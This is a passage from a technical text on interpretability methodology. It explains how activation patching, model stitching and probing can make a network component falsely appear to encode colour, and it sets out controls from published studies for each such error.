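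The experimenter should then repeat the procedure with several other senders. A second colour-trained model shows how well the joined model can perform with a suitable sender, and joining the receiver to itself shows what the trained layer contributes. Mai and colleagues used self-joins for this purpose and found that joins between different models outperformed them, so the trained layer alone did not explain the improvement.

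Testing other senders shows how much of a good score has nothing to do with learning about colour. These should include an untrained network and a model trained on the wrong property, such as one trained to name digits on random backgrounds.

Clustered noise is also a useful control, but to fit a stitch without labels, the experimenter must first pair the noise with images. One way is to give each image a random point from its class's cluster. The stitch can then learn the receiver's average activation for each class, which may be enough to classify every image correctly. A real sender therefore has to do better than noise within a class, for example by reproducing the difference between the receiver's responses to a red car and a blue one.

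Suppose the receiver is a colour-trained model that names an object's colour, and the joined model agrees with it on 88% of images when the sender is a second colour-trained model, 60% when the sender is greyscale-trained and 58% when it is untrained. The greyscale-trained sender evidently supplies some colour information, but hardly more than random weights would. The 28-point gap between the two trained senders suggests that colour training changed the early layers in ways a simple stitch could not make up for. If the untrained sender had also reached 88%, a trained sender's success would not be evidence that it had learned about colour.

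## How a patched component can seem to encode colour when it does not

A patched component can get a high restoration score without representing colour as such, just as experimenters can stitch random noise into a classifier without reducing its accuracy. This can happen for several reasons, and a control that rules out one often does not rule out the others.

### Evidence for the object's class

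Suppose a network decides whether a photograph shows an apple by adding up evidence from shape, s, and from redness, c:

e = 0.6s + 0.4c

m = max(0, e − 0.5)

output = 5m

| Image | s | c | m | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Grey copy of the red apple | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Grey apple with an unusually clear shape | 1.67 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Red fire engine | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

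Removing the colour from the first apple lowers the output from 2.5 to 0.5. Copying m from the colour run into the grey run brings the output back to 2.5, so m has a restoration score of 1.

Here m measures the total evidence for an apple. It encodes colour in the sense defined earlier, because it changes when colour changes and shape stays the same. But it would be wrong to call it a colour component, because a value of 0.5 can come from a red apple or from a grey one with a clearer shape, and a red object without an apple's shape leaves m at zero.

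Ablation gives the same false impression, because setting m to zero lowers the output by 2.5 for the red apple but by only 0.5 for its grey copy.

Using a green apple as the donor doesn't help, because it gives m the same value as the grey copy does. An object of another class with the same colour, such as the fire engine, is a better donor. Copying m from the fire engine into the grey apple's run lowers the output from 0.5 to 0, a restoration score of −0.25. Copying c raises the output to 2.5, as expected if c carries only redness.

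*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists patching correlated variables together among the method's main risks, and recommends control patches of unrelated states. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) uses two such controls. The experimenters patched activations between correct and false runs of a language model on the same prompt. One control used activations from a correct run on a different prompt, to test whether activations from any correct run would have the same effect. The other patched between two wrong runs, to test whether any change to the activations would have that effect.

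For colour, the first donor could be a photograph of a blue bus that the network classifies correctly. If patching in its activation restores the answer "apple", the patch is probably returning the network to more familiar conditions rather than supplying information about redness. The second donor could be another grey photograph of an apple that the network also gets wrong.

### Colour inferred from the object

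A network that recognises a banana in a greyscale photograph may have enough information to infer that bananas are yellow. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva tested this in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026), using images of 708 kinds of object, each with one of ten typical colours. They converted the images to greyscale and spread each image's brightness values evenly over the full range, so that white objects would not stand out as bright. They then trained linear probes to predict the typical colour from the activations of five vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2.

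The researchers tested each probe on kinds of object that were missing from its training data, so it could not just memorise that bananas are yellow. At the best layer of each model, the probes were still right for 40–44% of the objects, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour. With the original colour images, they were right for about 76–82%. Presumably the activations for a banana are similar enough to those for lemons and other yellow things that the probe gives the banana the same label.

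To check that no real colour had survived the conversion, Chen and colleagues also made grey copies of images from Visual-Counterfact, the dataset that includes blue bananas. Probes predicted the false colour of a recoloured object hardly better than chance, but they predicted an object's typical colour well above chance, whether the grey copy came from a normal image or a recoloured one. The information must therefore have come from the object's appearance, not from leftover colour.

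Object recognition explains much, but not all, of this result. The researchers trained a second probe to identify the object, then looked up the typical colour of the object it predicted, even when that prediction was wrong. In the later layers of four of the five models, this colour matched the first probe's prediction in about 55–65% of cases. Texture and material also survive greyscale conversion and may account for some of the rest. The accuracy of the colour predictions increased with model size, from 41.8% for the smallest version of DINOv2 to 48.0% for the largest.

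All of these models were trained on colour images, but a network trained only on greyscale images might give a similar result. The probe's labels supply the colour names, so the network only has to group objects in a way that happens to match those labels. If it represents bananas and lemons similarly because both are fruit, a probe can learn to label both yellow. Decoding objects' typical colours from such a network is therefore not evidence that it encodes colour.

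The same inference can mislead a patching experiment. Suppose a network labels an object's colour, and one component encodes only the object's identity. The network fails to recognise a banana in a grey photograph and outputs "grey". If the experimenter patches in the component's activation from the colour photograph, later layers receive the information that the object is a banana and may output "yellow". The component gets a high score although it never encoded the colour in the image. A photograph of a blue banana is a better source for the patched activation, because a component that encodes the visible colour should change the output to "blue", while one that encodes only identity should still change it to "yellow".

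A grey copy may also be a poor baseline. When Chen and colleagues asked three vision-language models what colour the object was in each of their greyscale images, the models correctly answered "gray" for only 15–23% of the objects. The researchers suggest that the models relied on the object's usual colour or were biased towards certain answers. If a model already answers "yellow" for a grey banana, there is little or no gap between the grey and colour results for a patch to close.

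### Routes that open only under patching

Patching one direction in a layer's activations, instead of the whole layer, can create an effect that the layer never has in normal use. Suppose a layer has two activations, with values (1, 0) for a colour image and (−1, 0) for its greyscale copy, and the rest of the network depends only on the second number. The first number varies with colour but has no effect, and the second is always zero, so the layer contributes nothing to the difference between the two outputs.

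To patch along a direction v of length 1, the experimenter changes the activation only as far as the two runs differ in that direction:

a_patched = a_grey + [(a_colour − a_grey) · v] v

With v = (1, 1)/√2, the bracket equals (2, 0) · (1, 1)/√2 = √2, so the patch adds (1, 1). This changes the grey activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output changes too. The second number changed only because the first differs between the colour and grey runs. Replacing both numbers with their values from the colour run would not have changed the output, because the second would have stayed at zero.

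A search for effective directions tends to find such cases. If v makes an angle θ with the first axis, the patch changes the second number by 2 cos θ sin θ, or sin 2θ. This change is zero along either axis and largest at 45°, midway between the axes of the number that varies and the one that affects the output. Distributed alignment search would therefore converge on that direction.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a real example in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model was given sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, and it had to predict the other name. If a sentence about Mary and John ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use it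 to choose the other name. The small network in layer 8 had seemed to contribute little.

Makelov and colleagues searched that small network for a direction that carries the position. Patching along the direction they found reduced the correct name's lead over the other name by 46.7%, while patching the small network's entire activation increased the lead by 8%. The weights that follow turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations cannot affect the small network's output. When they removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions and patched along the rest, the lead fell by only 13.5%. Patching along the removed part alone had no effect. Most of the original effect therefore depended on combining the two parts, as in the two-number example.

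Makelov and colleagues did the same for the last token's whole hidden state after layer 8, through which all information from earlier layers has to pass at that position. The direction they found there reduced the lead by 140.7%, so the other name usually came out ahead. When they removed an estimate of the ignored part, the reduction was still 127.5%. They accept that the model really uses this direction, and recommend searching at such bottlenecks.

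In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They point out that activations from real inputs cover only part of the available space, and that there is no reason to expect this part to avoid the directions that later weights ignore. Even a good direction will usually have a part that later weights ignore, so finding one is not a sign of error.

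Wu and colleagues support this with a three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an example. Given an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Makelov and colleagues treat the third unit as the true carrier of x and the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 as misleading. Wu and colleagues removed the part of the third unit's direction that does not affect the output, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculated that a patch along this vector kept only 20% of the effect, so the true direction would also count as an illusion by that test.

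However, the 20% depends on the vector's length. A patch along a direction uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length restores the full effect. The misleading direction also keeps its full effect, because the network has a single output and only one direction affects it. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions after rescaling. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the small network outputs 768 numbers.

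Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the experiments. The direction in the small network changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also note that the correct name's lead can shrink by half without changing the answer, for example if its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so three components with such an effect could together change it. In a second experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that this training may only have produced a direction that returns the donor's answer.

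The two groups disagree more about what to call the problem than about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found the name's position in the hidden state after layer 8, where patching changed 70% of answers. They found hardly any of it in the small network, where patching changed 4%. They credit Makelov and colleagues with advancing the field. Makelov and colleagues concede that nobody has a firm definition of a true explanation, and that the small network could in principle contain two real signals that normally cancel. They think such signals are unlikely, partly because their search found an even more effective direction after they replaced the small network's weights with random ones.

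A colour experiment can use the same checks. If patching a "colour direction" changes the answer but patching the whole component does not, patching the direction may have activated a route that the network doesn't normally use. If the search for a direction works equally well in a layer with random weights, its success in the trained layer is weak evidence of what that layer learned.

### Activations outside the normal range

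Patching can produce activations that no image would. In the two-number example, the patched activation is (0, 1), which neither a colour image nor a greyscale one ever produces. The later layers learned to process normal activations, so their response to unfamiliar ones may have little to do with how they usually work.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patching can easily produce activations unlike normal ones. Suppose the normal activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1, and the experimenter copies the first unit's value from a run at (1, 0) into a run at (0, 1). Both original activations are normal, but the patched one, (1, 1), is outside the disc. This can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They also measured real activations after three common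 kinds of intervention, including distributed alignment search. In each case, the altered activations differed more from normal ones than normal ones differed from each other.

Such a difference is harmless if it does not affect later layers. Grant and colleagues construct another example in which the difference is harmful. A layer's four activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. One unit in the next layer adds the first two activations, subtracts the other two, and sets negative totals to zero. None of the four normal inputs activates this unit.

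A common way to turn a B activation into an A activation is to add the average difference between the classes, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the first B activation to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the silent unit's total becomes 0.5. The network now outputs "A", as the experimenter predicted, but only because of a unit that plays no part in recognising A. When Grant and colleagues moved the patched activation back among the normal activations for class A, the effect disappeared.

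An unusual activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the patched network outputs "A" until a separate input reaches 0.75, then switches to a third class. Without the patch, that input would have to reach 1. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing a patch in several contexts. For colour, this could mean repeating the patch with the apple on different backgrounds.

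Patches between paired models are especially prone to this problem because the activation comes from a differently trained model, and the receiving model may never have produced anything like it. Patching a whole component within one model at least uses an activation that the model can produce, even if its combination with the other components is new.

### Detecting unusual activity

A simple safeguard is to measure how far a patched activation is from ordinary ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the activations normally vary in each direction. It flags distances above 2 and treats a flagged patch as suspect if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output. The threshold should depend on the size of the component, because for a component with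 64 normally distributed activations, an ordinary, unpatched activation already has a distance of about 8. The effect-size rule also can't distinguish a false colour effect from a real one, since both can be large.

More recent work suggests that distance at the patched component is the wrong thing to measure. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden routes in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit activated only when its input exceeded the highest value any test prompt produced, so it didn't affect the models' normal answers. They could tell which successful patches had depended on the planted routes by switching those routes off.

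They then tested whether various warning signs could identify patches that worked through a planted route. They scored each sign by the probability that it would rank such a patch above one that worked normally, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one task, the models had to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The distance from the patched activation to the nearest normal one scored 0.21–0.46 on this task. Patches that used a planted route tended to produce activations closer to normal ones than the other patches did, perhaps because a small change was enough to activate the route. The Mahalanobis distance gave inconsistent results.

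A test of the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited every later unit to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, ran the patched model again, and measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. This test scored 0.82–1.00 when the planted route pushed individual units outside their normal range. It was much less reliable when the route was spread over 128 units that each stayed within range, scoring 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the later activations towards normal combinations helped in only some of these cases, and Liu and Chen consider the problem unsolved.

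They also confirmed that searches tend to find hidden routes. When they ran distributed alignment search on the "he" or "she" task in models with the more visible kinds of planted route, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on those routes. In GPT-2, penalising the search for producing unusual activity in later layers cut the share of successes that depended mainly on such routes from nearly all to under 5%. The search still succeeded in 87–89% of cases, compared with 94–98% without the penalty.

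These figures show what can happen when a hidden route exists, but they don't measure how often one does. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on units outside their normal range, and no patch of a whole activation did. Results were less trustworthy when the researchers barred a search from using the most obvious directions. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of that search's successes on a grammar task showed this warning sign. The low figures for standard interventions are only partly reassuring, because the same test detected at most 2.6% of the planted routes that stayed within range.

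For colour, whole-component patches therefore seem safer than searched directions, at least within one model. Limiting later units to their normal range also suits patches into a colour-trained model, which has a normal way of processing colour. The results are harder to interpret in a grey-trained model, where later units may leave their normal range only because colour information has reached them for the first time. Limiting them could then remove a real effect. A patch into a grey-trained model can show that the activation is enough to change the model's answer, but it can't identify the model's normal colour mechanism, because the model has none.

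### Measures that favour some components

A patch or ablation can also work exactly as intended and still give a misleading score, because an average over many test items hides which items produced it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, found such a case in language models. They weakened either the early or the late layers by moving their activations 20% of the way towards an average, then measured how much worse the models predicted text three tokens ahead. They compared solutions to maths problems with encyclopedia articles:

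I = (early damage on maths − early damage on articles) − (late damage on maths − late damage on articles)

Li and colleagues found a positive overall effect in all five models they tested, including 0.025 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.043 in Llama-3.2-3B. In the three models they analysed in detail, the effect was positive only for predictions of blank spaces, and zero or negative for words, numbers and punctuation. Leaving out the spaces changed the overall effect to −0.025 in Qwen and −0.033 in Llama, so the original positive values don't show that early layers specialise in mathematics.

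The cause was a change in the models' default answer. With the late layers weakened, the models predicted a space at 70–91% of positions in the maths solutions, whatever the correct answer was. Where a space was correct, their accuracy rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. Spaces were the correct answer at 8–10% of positions in the maths solutions but less than 3% in the articles, so the new default helped much more with maths. Weakening the late layers therefore seemed to damage maths performance less, which made the early layers look more important for maths.

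The positive overall result remained when Li and colleagues made the intervention disturb both kinds of text equally, so it did not depend on one kind being disturbed more strongly. Separating the predictions by type did expose the error.

Suppose an image classifier scores 90% on both a set of colourful photographs and a set of dull ones, and ablating a late layer makes it answer "lemon" every time. If lemons make up 20% of the colourful set and 3% of the dull set, accuracy falls by 70 points on the colourful set and 87 points on the dull set. The layer seems to matter less for colourful images, but only because the colourful set contains more lemons. Using a colour and a greyscale copy of every photograph avoids this particular imbalance, since both sets then contain the same objects.

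It doesn't avoid a second imbalance that Li and colleagues found. In another experiment, the models predicted the very next token, and the early layers again seemed more important for maths, this time for ordinary words. The intact models had predicted more of these words correctly in the maths solutions than in the articles. Ablation mostly removes correct answers, so there were more to lose in the maths solutions. The researchers then split the words by whether each intact model had predicted them correctly, and gave the two groups the same weight in both kinds of text. The effect shrank from 0.009–0.015 to almost nothing.

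The choice of test images can make a component seem to encode colour, and paired models are prone to this problem because their accuracies usually differ before any ablation. Experimenters should therefore report results separately for each class, and for images that the intact model classified correctly and incorrectly. If a component's colour effect comes from a single class, or disappears when the groups are weighted equally, it probably reflects the choice of test images.

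### Controls for patching

A patch may also change the answer only because it is large. To test this, the experimenter adds many random vectors, one at a time, each the same length as the change made by the colour patch. The colour patch should have a clearly larger effect than nearly all of them. This control won't expose a false route that a search has found, because the search has already picked an unusually effective direction.

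| Error | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The component carries evidence for the object's class | A grey image with a clearer shape restores the answer just as well | Use a donor of another class with the same colour |
| The network infers colour from the object's identity | A blue banana as donor produces the answer "yellow" | Use recoloured donors, and ask for the visible colour |
| The patch opens a route that the network does not normally use | Patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole component | Remove the part of the direction that later weights ignore, and repeat the search in a layer with random weights |
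| The receiver never meets the patched state in normal use | Later units leave their normal range, or the effect changes with the background | Limit later units to their normal range, and repeat the patch on other images |
| Any disturbance of that size would change the answer | Random changes work about as well as the colour patch | Use random directions of equal size |
| The measure favours some components | The effect comes from one class or from a new default answer | Separate the results by class and by whether the intact model was correct, then give the groups equal weight |
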